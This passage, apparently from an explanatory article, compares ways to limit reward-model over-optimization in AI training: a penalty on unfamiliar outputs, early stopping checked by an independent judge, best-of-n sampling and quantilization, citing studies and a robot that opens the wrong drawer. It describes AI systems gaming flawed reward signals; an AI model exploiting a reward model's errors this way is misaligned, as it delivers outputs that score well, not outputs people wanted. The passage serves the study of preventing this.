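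The penalty discourages unfamiliar outputs, correct or not, so it does little to prevent errors that were already common, such as the robot opening the wrong drawer. It also prevents some real improvement. When Tamber and colleagues doubled the penalty, the language model trained with the ordinary reward model won 52.5% of comparisons with its starting version instead of 55.5%.

Stopping early avoids errors that appear only after a long search, but developers have to know when to stop. Bukharin and colleagues could see that performance peaked after 50 steps in their simulation because they had the true score. Without the true score, developers need a separate judge that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences. Judging with PaLM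 2 revealed more cases in which further optimization made the outputs worse.

Developers can also generate n outputs from the original model and use the one with the highest score. This makes any given output at most n times as likely as before. If a disastrous error occurs once in a million outputs, choosing the best of 64 raises its probability to at most about 1 in 16,000. The developers have to generate 64 outputs for every one they use, and they never get anything the original model wouldn't have produced.

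An optimizer can also choose at random among good options instead of taking the best, a method called quantilization. If it picks from the top 10% of the original model's outputs, no output becomes more than ten times as likely as before, however many outputs it considers. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the average choice is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. This limit also gives little protection against common errors. If the robot's wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores, they would fill the top 10%, and the robot would always open the wrong drawer.
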